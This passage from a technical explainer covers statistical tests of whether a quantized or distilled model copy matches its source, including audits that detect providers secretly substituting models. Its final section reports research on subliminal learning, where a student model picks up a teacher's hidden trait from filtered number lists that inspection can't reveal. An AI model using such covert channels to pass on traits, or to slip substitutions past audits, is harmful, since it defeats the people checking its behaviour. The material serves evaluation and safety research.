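TOST checks only whether the average scores are close. In the earlier case of 1,000 items with a net difference of zero and 10% churn, the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the copy passes at a 2-point margin even though 100 results changed. Testing more items makes the interval narrower but does not reveal the churn. With 10,000 items and 34% churn, as in the geography test, the interval would shrink to about ±1 point, and the copy would pass easily even though a third of the results changed.

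A claim that the copy matches its source on individual items needs its own limit on how much the two may differ. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* covers tests for measurements such as blood levels. These tests require a stated proportion of individual differences, say 90%, to lie within set bounds. When each item is scored as right or wrong, the corresponding requirement is a maximum churn, meaning the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

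The tester should compare the cap with an upper confidence bound on the churn, which is the highest true rate that the data don't rule out, because the observed churn could be low by luck. The boiler company's specification allows losses in at most 5% of all conversations. The company observed 150 losses in 4,000 conversations, or 3.75%, and the exact 95% upper bound is about 4.3%, so the copy passes. The company limited only losses because gains are welcome. A researcher who wanted a stand-in for the source would limit losses and gains together, and might also count changes from one wrong answer to another, which affected a further 11% of the items in the Qwen comparison.

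Some answers would change even without copying, because the same model can answer differently on different hardware or when the server groups requests differently. Kübler and colleagues point out that Dutta and colleagues overlook this in their case for flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured the effect on two models that choose one option from a fixed list, such as a list of possible purposes for a customer's message. They gave every version the same 2,400 questions and counted how many decisions changed.

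| What changed | Model with 9 billion parameters | Model with 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp server, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving program, batch size or low-level routine, 16-bit | 6–10 | 13–16 |
| Quantization from 16 to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
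| Quantization from 16 to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Four-bit quantization changed far more decisions than anything else. The 8-bit results are harder to judge because restarting a model can change almost as many decisions. One 8-bit version changed 21, and restarting a 4-bit model changed 20. That 8-bit version ran on llama.cpp, where restarts changed nothing, so restarts can't explain its changes. The comparison has to use the noise of the setup the copy runs on. One repeat may not be enough to measure that noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

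On a full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original. It missed 436 questions that the original had answered correctly, correctly answered 430 that the original had missed, and gave a different wrong answer to 134.

The boiler company can measure noise by running the source twice on the same 4,000 conversations. Suppose the second run fails 100 problems that the first run solved, or 2.5% of all conversations, and solves 100 that the first run failed. A perfect copy would behave like another run of the source and also lose about 2.5%, so any limit below that would fail it. The actual copy lost 3.75%, so about 1.25 points are due to copying. The company should calculate an interval for this excess from the same conversations, and should use the same server software and settings for all the runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland found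 that changes from different causes don't simply add up, so subtracting a published noise figure for another setup would be unreliable. For models that choose their words at random, comparing the output distributions gives a fuller comparison.

### Results by subgroup

A copy can also pass an overall limit while doing much worse on a small group of inputs. Suppose 200 of the company's 4,000 conversations are about one old boiler model. The copy lost 25 of those conversations and gained 5, while on the other 3,800 it lost 125 and gained 125. The entire net loss comes from the old boiler, where the copy's score is 10 points lower. The 90% interval for that group runs from about −14 to −6 points, so the copy clearly fails there, although it passed overall on both the average and the limit on losses.

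In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found this kind of concentration in image classifiers. They mostly studied pruning, which sets a chosen share of a network's weights to zero. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks and compared them with 30 unpruned ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They looked for classes that had gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change, and for images where the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

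| Version | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7% | | |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves average accuracy by losing accuracy on a few classes. Their results support this for heavy pruning, but the evidence for 16-bit weights is much weaker. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance, so 58 is close to the number expected if there were no effect. The 2,019 images probably reflect mostly differences between separately trained groups of networks. If so, they are a noise floor like the one Blagojevich and Sunderland measured, and about two fifths of the 5,136 images at 90% pruning might have changed anyway.

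The affected images were difficult. An unpruned network got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Some of the changes therefore happened where the correct answer was doubtful, and comparing the copy's answer with the source's is more informative than comparing it with the label.

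Blagojevich and Sunderland report a similar concentration in language models. On a set of customer requests, 4-bit versions of the smaller model changed 2.0–2.6% of decisions about requests outside the system's scope but only 0.2% of decisions about other requests. The changes went in both directions, so the model's ability to recognize out-of-scope requests did not measurably fall. A tester who measured only accuracy in that subgroup would have missed these changes, so each subgroup needs figures for both churn and net difference.

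Testers should choose the subgroups before seeing results, or treat any surprising subgroup result as tentative until they check it on new data. They also need enough items in each subgroup. At 7% churn and a 2-point margin, a subgroup needs about 1,500 conversations for 80% power, so 200 conversations about an old boiler can reveal a large loss but can't establish a match. The company would have to collect more conversations about the boiler or declare a wider margin for that subgroup.

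### Testing several margins at once

A full specification contains many limits, but testing them all doesn't make a wrong acceptance more likely if the copy has to pass every test. If the copy exceeds one margin, the test for that margin has at most a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. The copy can't be accepted without passing that test, so the overall chance of a wrong acceptance is also at most 5%, and no correction for the number of tests is needed. If the company instead accepted a copy that passed any one of ten tests, the chance of at least one wrong pass could reach 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

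Requiring a copy to pass every test lowers the chance that a good copy is accepted. If ten independent tests each have 90% power, a copy that matches its source on all ten measures will pass every test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Tests on the same conversations are usually correlated, which raises this figure, but testers can't rely on that correlation when the tests cover separate subgroups.

For a matching copy to have an 80% chance of passing all ten independent tests, each test needs a power of about 97.8%. At 7% churn and a 2-point margin, this takes about 2,700 conversations per test instead of 1,500. For ten languages the company would need 27,000 conversations, which is a little more than a day's traffic. But if only 1% of customers use a language, there are only 200 conversations a day in it, so collecting its 2,700 would take about two weeks.

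## Comparing outputs that vary from run to run

If a system chooses its outputs at random, comparing one answer per item can mislead a tester. The driver from the first section turns right at a crossroads 80% of the time and left 20%. A perfect copy would make the same choice as the driver on only 68% of visits (0.8² + 0.2²), but a copy that always turns right would do so on 80%. A tester who counted agreements would therefore rate the copy that always turns right above the perfect one.

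Setting a language model's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but the test then leaves out the sampled replies that customers usually receive. To include them, the tester has to collect several outputs from each model for the same input and compare the distributions.

### A two-sample test, step by step

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks whether companies that claim to serve a publicly released model over the internet actually do. It uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The same test can compare a source model with its copy.

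The tester starts by collecting replies. In the main experiments, each of the 25 prompts was a request to continue a Wikipedia snippet in one of five languages. Each system wrote about 10 continuations per prompt, or 250 in all, each up to 50 tokens long.

Next, the tester needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. They gave replies to different prompts a similarity of zero.

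The tester then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity of two source replies) + (average similarity of two copy replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a source reply and a copy reply)

In the crossroads example, each "reply" is a single choice, and the similarity is 1 if two choices match and 0 otherwise. MMD² is 0.68 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02 for a copy that turns right 90% of the time, and 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.08 for the copy that always turns right. A perfect copy has an MMD of zero, so MMD ranks the three copies correctly.

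Finally, the tester must check whether the observed distance could be due to chance. If the source and copy have the same distribution, the labels showing which model produced each reply are arbitrary. So the tester pools the replies, shuffles the labels and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.012. Gao and colleagues mostly used a variant that draws fresh pairs of samples from the source, but shuffling gave similar results.

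With 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). Power varied widely between models. The table gives the share of tests that detected quantization, and the false alarm rate when comparing a model with itself.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
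| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The kernel also misses some differences because it compares replies one position at a time. Suppose a customer asks whether a smell is dangerous. The source replies "Yes, leave" half the time and "No, stay" the other half, while the copy replies "Yes, stay" half the time and "No, leave" the other half. At each position the two systems use the same words with the same frequencies, so the MMD is exactly zero and no number of samples will reveal the difference. Other kernels can detect any difference given enough samples, but they had less power at realistic sample sizes.

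In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for four Llama models. They flagged 11 as differing from the published models, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of one provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

### What more access allows

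A tester who can run the source and read its token probabilities can use the rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the copy and 100 from the source, then scores each reply by how highly the source ranks its tokens among the likely next tokens. If the copy matches, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 source replies when sorted by score. Over 100 prompts, its positions should be evenly spread, and a standard test checks whether they are.

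Zhu and colleagues mixed replies from a quantized model with replies from the original, in proportions from 0 to 100%, and averaged each test's power over all proportions. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test averaged 39%, 64% and 59%, while the MMD test averaged 21%, 63% and 50% with the same number of replies from the suspect system. Both tests mostly missed 8-bit versions. The rank test averaged 5% on two of them, no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

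The rank test is less sensitive to formatting than the MMD test. On one commercial endpoint, the MMD test raised an alarm every time because the provider left out a space at the start of each reply. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%. But because the rank test reduces each reply to one score, a copy could replace some replies with quite different ones that have similar scores and still pass.

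Giving the source and the copy the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, removes most of the sampling noise. Many language model servers pick a token by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the largest total. If the source and copy use the same random numbers, they can pick different tokens only if their logits differ. At the crossroads, two runs of the source with the same seed would match every time instead of 68% of the time, and the copy that turns right 90% of the time would match the source on 90% of visits.

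Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built a method on this idea in *DiFR*. The tester runs the source over the text that the other system wrote. At each token, the tester finds which token the source would have picked with the same seed, and how far that token's total exceeds the total of the token actually written. The average of these gaps measures the difference between the systems. For honest servers, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a 4-bit quantized model from the source almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits.

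Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. This version detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, but it can't check how the system samples tokens.

| What the tester can use | Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from both systems | MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | 250 replies from each | 8-bit versions of some models; changed combinations of words |
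| Text, and the source's token probabilities | Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 replies from the copy and 10,000 from the source | Most 8-bit versions; different replies with similar scores |
| The source's weights and shared seeds | Token comparison (Karvonen and colleagues) | One pass of the source over the copy's text | Very small changes, if the acceptable hardware varies |
| Activations of both systems | Activation comparison (Karvonen and colleagues) | Changes to the copy's server | Faults in sampling |

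The boiler company owns both models, so it has full access to them. Shared seeds would work if its distilled copy has the same vocabulary and sampling procedure as the source, although the copy's outputs would differ from the source's far more often than a quantized copy's would. Comparing activations only makes sense if the two models have the same internal design. Neither method works on a person or an animal, because nobody can reset the randomness in a brain.

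### Which changes count as differences

The results of the more recent audits depend heavily on what the tester regards as the same system. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, and compared how often they chose each option. Five such questions and 250 requests detected most cases in which one of 16 current models had replaced another. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But for some models, even minor changes to the settings made the test report a substitution when the model was the same. The method is also a poor guide to fidelity, because the options a copy picks reveal little about how it handles a situation such as a gas leak.

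An honest provider may choose its own temperature, add instructions or discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore calibrated several tests to raise few false alarms under any of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations. After this calibration, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had no power to detect a provider that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

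The paper's own test fits a single temperature to the whole batch of replies and counts those that are still very unlikely under the claimed model at that temperature. Across four settings, it detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When one older model answered 10% of longer requests, the test never detected it.

This is a sensible design for catching a dishonest provider, but it would hide some differences that matter in a copy. At a temperature of 0.63, the 80/20 driver turns right 90% of the time, so a test that fits the temperature would treat the 90/10 copy as the same driver at a different temperature. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) leaves temperature changes out of its audits because a provider makes no extra profit from them. Someone who relies on the copy to behave like its source has reason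 to include them, since the chess model played much better at a low temperature.

### Why equality is the wrong hypothesis

All these tests assume that the two systems are equal and look for evidence that they differ. As with McNemar's test, finding no such evidence does not establish a match. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B passed 88% of the time, and the original model passed 94% of the time when compared with itself. A tester therefore learns almost nothing from a pass about which of the two they have.

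But with enough samples, a test for exact equality will almost always find a difference. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. Special routines can prevent this variation, but only if the hardware and software stay the same.

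Karvonen and colleagues found that switching to a different software library changed one model's outputs about as much as using 8-bit working memory did. They considered this too much to accept as noise and left that library out of their main baseline. Another tester could reasonably have decided otherwise, so the specification should list which hardware and software count as equivalent.

### Testing against a distance margin

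Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, reverse the hypotheses, as TOST does for average scores. Their null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least θ, a margin set in advance, and they accept a match only if they can reject that hypothesis.

The more cautious of their two methods uses the fact that the true distance can't exceed the observed distance plus the sampling errors of the two samples. To estimate those errors, the tester draws new samples at random from each system's own replies, with replacement, and measures how far each new sample is from the one it came from. Adding the two distances and repeating this many times gives a range of values. If η is the value that 95% of them stay below, the copy passes when

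observed MMD + η < θ

Suppose the boiler company's source model recommends refilling the system in 80% of its replies to a question about low pressure, and booking an engineer in the other 20%. The company allows the copy's rates to differ from these by up to 5 percentage points. With two possible answers, the MMD is √2 times the difference in rates, so θ is about 0.071. The calculation is easier to follow in percentage points.

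| Replies from each system | Allowance for sampling error | Largest observed difference that passes | Chance that a perfect copy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8 points | None | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1 point | 42% |
| 4,000 | 2 points | 3 points | Over 99% |

When there are only two possible answers, TOST would be less strict than the kernel test. With 1,000 replies from each system, it would allow an observed difference of about 2 percentage points. The kernel test has the advantage of also working when there are many possible answers.

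Liu and Gandy's other method replaces the resampling with a normal approximation. It passes more good copies, but in their experiments it also passed too many bad ones when the margin was small. Showing that a copy closely matches its source requires a small margin, so the resampling method is the better choice.

They also suggest setting θ to the smallest margin at which the test would have a chosen power. This makes the margin depend on the amount of data, so a company that collected fewer replies would get a wider margin. It is better to set the margin according to the harm a difference could do, and then use the same calculation to find the number of replies needed.

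A margin on whole texts is hard to interpret, because few people could say what an MMD of 0.1 between two sets of paragraphs means for a customer. Sorting the outputs into categories first makes the margin easier to set. *AgentProv* (2026) does this for AI agents by applying the MMD to the agent's choice of tool instead of the text it writes.

### How many samples a general guarantee needs

Statisticians have worked out how many samples it takes to compare two distributions over k possible outputs when nothing else is known about them. In the table, ε is a total variation distance, and the formulas leave out constant factors. The last two columns use ε = 0.1.

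| Question | Samples needed | One million possible outputs | All texts of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: does the copy follow the source's known probabilities, or is it at least ε away? | √k / ε² | 100,000 | 10^130 |
| Closeness: the same, but with only samples from both systems | The larger of k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √k / ε² | 220,000 | 10^172 |
| Tolerant testing: is the distance below one limit or above another that is ε higher? | k / (ε² log k) | 7 million | 10^255 |

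The last column assumes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses. Tolerant testing is the relevant case because a real copy always differs a little from its source, but it also needs the most samples. Guaranteeing a match on every individual text is also impractical. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a tester who can only query a model would need, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are possible texts.

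These figures describe the worst case. Real replies concentrate on a few likely tokens at each position, which is why Gao and colleagues could detect many changes with 250 replies. But detecting some differences is much easier than ruling out all of them. Agarwal and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by approximating a simplified language model with a weighted automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, and testing the automaton instead. This research is at an early stage, and *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost* (Agarwal and Thakkar, 2025) still listed testing such distributions as an open question.

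Comparing output probabilities is more practical. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole replies equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences over replies sampled from the source. A tester can therefore estimate it from a modest number of replies, without listing all possible texts. Small divergences per token add up over a reply. If the divergence were 0.004 nats per token, the figure that Xin and colleagues measured for their closer copy, a 50-token reply would have a divergence of 0.2 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies could then be as high as 0.32 (√(0.2/2)).

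### A difference on 1 prompt in 10,000

Suppose a copy behaves exactly like its source except on 1 prompt in 10,000, where its replies are completely different. A random set of 25 prompts contains an affected one about 0.25% of the time (1 − 0.9999^25). The other 99.75% of the time, the test can't find the difference, however many replies it collects for each prompt.

Using more prompts helps, but the tester needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Collecting 10 replies per prompt from each system would then produce 600,000 replies. The tester must also examine each prompt separately, because an average would hide the difference. If the source always refers an emergency and the copy never does, MMD² on that prompt is 2, which adds only 0.0002 to the average over 10,000 prompts. A harmless shift of 1 percentage point between two answers on every prompt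 would give the same average.

Testing 30,000 prompts separately requires a p-value threshold of about 0.0000017 for each to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. With ten replies per prompt from each system, the p-value can't fall below about 0.00001, even if the two sets have nothing in common, so the tester would need at least 12 from each. The tester can use fewer replies by picking out the few prompts with the largest differences and testing only those again with new replies.

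Shared seeds reduce the cost further, because one reply per prompt is enough for a first look. At 300 tokens per reply, 30,000 prompts come to 9 million tokens, which would cost tens of dollars at the prices Karvonen and colleagues mention. Here too, the tester should look at the largest gaps, not only the average. When Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault affecting 1% of tokens, the average gap sometimes missed it on one model, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it.

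## Telling copied behavior from behavior that similar models share anyway

A copy can agree with its source for reasons other than copying. Two models that answer most questions correctly will agree on most questions, even if they were developed independently. Low churn therefore shows that the source and copy behave alike on the tested items, but not that the copy got its behavior from the source.

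For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a copy got a behavior from its source or would have had it anyway. If every competent model tells customers who smell gas to leave the building, the boiler company only needs its copy to do the same. The difference matters if someone claims that the copy reproduces what sets the source apart. It also matters for untested inputs, because agreement that comes from general competence is no reason to expect the copy to share the source's unusual habits.

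### How accuracy produces agreement

Stanton and colleagues give the example of three separately trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of items, because they are both right on at most 55% and both wrong on at most 5%. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because they are both right on at least that many. Someone who ranked the models by agreement would therefore call the 75% model a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model is, although neither was copied from it.

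Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare the judgments of two people:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both systems are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two models with 90% accuracy, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If they actually agree on 91% of items, then

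κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

so an impressive 91% is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ in terms of copying. Suppose a system copies another's result on some items and responds independently on the rest. If the two systems are equally accurate, κ is the share of results copied. In the example, copying half the results gives 50% agreement, and 82% chance agreement on the other half adds 41%, for a total of 91%.

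κ is harder to interpret when the two systems differ in accuracy. For models with 95% and 75% accuracy, chance agreement is 72.5% and the highest possible agreement is 80%, so κ can't exceed 0.27. If one system is always right, κ is zero whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test items so that the reference system gets half of them right, because κ then equals the share of copied results even if the accuracies differ. Items chosen this way don't represent ordinary use, so a tester should report the result separately.

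κ is also noisy. With 400 items, Klein and colleagues found that a 95% confidence interval still spans about 0.2, and more if the systems are nearly always right. To calculate the interval, a tester can resample the items and recompute κ many times.

### Shared errors without copying

κ removes the agreement that comes from accuracy, but not the agreement that arises because different models find the same items hard. In the earlier case of 1,000 items, source and copy each missed 100 and shared 50 of those misses. They agreed on 90% of items, which gives a κ of 0.44. Now suppose that 800 of the items are easy for any model, and that two unrelated models each have an even chance on each of the other 200. On average, each misses 100 items and they share 50. The results are the same as before, without any copying.

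Real models can share even more of their errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers trained on the same large collection of photographs. The highest κ was 0.793, between a 121-layer network and an 18-layer network from different design families, although neither was trained to imitate the other.

They also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, on 1,280 images in which an object's shape suggested one answer and its texture another. CORnet-S had a κ of 0.066 with people, while ResNet-50, an ordinary network, had 0.068. People had a κ of 0.331 with one another, so a much closer match was possible. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, so CORnet-S behaved much more like an ordinary network than like a person. Without ResNet-50 for comparison, a tester could have taken CORnet-S's small positive κ with people as a first sign of success.

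ResNet-50 was in effect a control copy, a comparison system made without the source's information. A control copy shows how much agreement occurs without copying, and the tester can credit copying only for the actual copy's agreement above that level.

### Why distilled copies fall short

Stanton and colleagues applied this idea to distillation in 2021. They trained their copies only on the source's probabilities, without the correct labels, and often gave the copy the same design as the source, so a perfect match was possible in principle.

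In one easy case, a copy matched its source almost completely. The source was a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, and it classified 84–86% of test images correctly. The copy was trained on the source's outputs for 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. It then agreed with the source on over 99% of test images. Competence can't explain this agreement, because the source was wrong on at least 14% of the images, so the copy must have reproduced nearly all of its errors.

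The result was very different on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Agreement between a 56-layer source network and a copy with the same design stayed below 80%, even when the researchers added artificially generated images. For sources that combined five networks, the best of many training procedures reached 86% agreement.

Stanton and colleagues made control copies by applying the same procedure to a second, independently trained source, then measured how often these copies agreed with the original source. The control copies often agreed with it nearly as much as the actual copies did. Much of the agreement on CIFAR-100 therefore came from learning the task rather than the particular source.

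The researchers considered two main explanations for the poor match. The copy might have matched the source on its training images but had too few of them to determine its behavior on other images, or the training might have failed to produce a match even on the training images. Training the copy on more varied images, or on images the source had never seen, raised agreement on test images only slightly. Agreement on the training images was also imperfect, and it fell as the researchers made the training set larger or more varied. With the heaviest image distortions, a copy of a single network agreed with that network on only 60% of the copy's training images.

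The copy's imperfect match with its source points mainly to failed optimization. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer network, the copy's agreement with the source on the training images rose only from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the copy from a mixture of the source's final weights and random ones. When the source's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the copy still matched the source poorly after training, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting from the source's initial weights didn't help (77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2% from random weights).

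A quantized model starts as a rounded version of its source's final weights, which probably helps explain how Xin and colleagues got theirs so close to its source by training it further on the source's probabilities. A distilled copy of a different size has no such starting point.

### Distillation against two controls

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025, revised 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers trained 4,189 models of nine designs on seven datasets of images, sounds and text. In the main experiments, each copy had the same design and initial weights as its source. The researchers typically trained three sources for each task and ten copies of each source at every setting.

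Each copy learned from a mixture of the correct labels and the source's probabilities, with a weight α of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the source. There were two kinds of control:

- An independently trained twin had the same design and initial weights as the source, but learned only from the labels and saw the data in a different order.
- A uniform-target control went through the same procedure as the copy, but the researchers replaced the source's probabilities with equal probabilities for every label. This keeps any general benefit of training on softer targets while removing all information about the source.

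They counted behavior as transferred only if the copies were significantly closer to the source than both controls were on most measures. The table shows how often each system's top answer matched the source's, for the first source on each task. The copies shown have α = 0.9, and the uniform-target figure is for the weight that gave the most agreement.

| Task | Twin | Uniform target | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
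| House numbers | 95.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Photographs | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Photographs, source trained on distorted images | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% |
| Spoken commands | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| City sounds | 80.8% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

On house numbers, a control with no information about the source agreed with it as often as the copy did. On ordinary photographs, the copy agreed with the source only 0.2 points more often than the twin did. The twin and the source were each right on about 60.5% of these photographs, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 24% of them. Two models can therefore share many specific mistakes even if neither learned from the other. Without the controls, the copies' agreement with the source would have looked like good evidence of copying.

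Accuracy was no better as evidence of copying, because the uniform-target control produced the most accurate models in most of the image and sound experiments. However, distillation gave the best accuracy on Shakespeare and when a smaller network learned from a larger one on ImageNet.

Transfer was much stronger when the source fitted its training data imperfectly. The source trained on ordinary photographs got 99.98% of its training images right, so its outputs on them nearly matched the labels and gave the copy little extra to learn. The source trained on distorted images got 84% right, and its copies moved well beyond both controls. Someone who wants a faithful copy should therefore train it on inputs where the source's outputs differ from the labels, usually ones the source has not memorized.

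Mason-Williams and colleagues then separated the items the source got right from those it got wrong. Where transfer was substantial, it was mostly of errors. On Shakespeare, agreement with the source rose by up to 10 points over the best control where the source was wrong, but by just over 2 points where it was right. When a copy's width increased from 10% to 100% of the source's, the gain on errors grew more than fivefold and the gain on correct answers grew about 2.4-fold.

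They explain this with the training objective. On each training item, a copy that fits the objective perfectly gives each wrong label α times the probability that the source gives it. If the source gives a wrong label a probability of 20%, the copy's target is 18% when α is 0.9 and 2% when α is 0.1. The objective therefore pulls the copy toward the source's particular mistakes. Another, simpler reason to expect the asymmetry is that models that have learned the same task already agree on most of the items the source gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to increase there.

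The researchers treat this as a safety problem, since distillation can pass on faults. Errors are the most useful evidence for a tester checking whether a copy resembles this particular source. In one experiment, the researchers trained a source on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". On unaltered text, the source continued "th" with "a" 454 times. Copies with α = 0.9 did so 436 times on average and the twins 106 times, presumably because words such as "that" also begin with "tha". Subtracting the twins' count leaves about 330 of the 436 cases attributable to the source's altered habit.

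These results suggest that distillation can pass on a source's idiosyncratic behavior, but does so inconsistently. The evidence is thin for large language models, because the language models in this study predict single characters from a set of 65, and Stanton and colleagues' only text experiment used a small classifier of film reviews. A large model trained on millions of another model's long replies might match its source much more or much less closely than these models did.

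### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering the lists, they trained a student on 10,000 of them, starting from the same base model as the teacher. They trained a control student on lists the model wrote without the instruction. When asked for a favorite animal, students trained on the teacher's lists often named the teacher's favorite.

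The effect was sometimes very large. In a version with politicians, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student whose teacher favored Trump named him in about 78%. But the effect was weaker in a second model and almost absent in a third, and some students became less likely than the control to name their teacher's animal. A simple statistical classifier could hardly tell number lists by a teacher that favored pandas from the control lists, so a tester can't rely on inspecting the training data.

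Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required teacher and student to share a base model. They argue that if two models start from the same weights, training one to match the other's outputs on any data tends to move its weights in the same direction. More recent studies show that a shared base strengthens the effect but isn't always necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 before training.

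In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, mainly using small models called Pythia. The table shows how many student runs gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median increase in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
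|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This matters for distilled copies because they often learn from probabilities.

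Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found it when they trained all the weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a trait transfers only if adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations could also produce it.

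That account may be too narrow. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained with the same settings and random seed on the base model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6%. In a stronger version, the student reached 59.8%, while the best fixed addition to the activations reached 48.8%.

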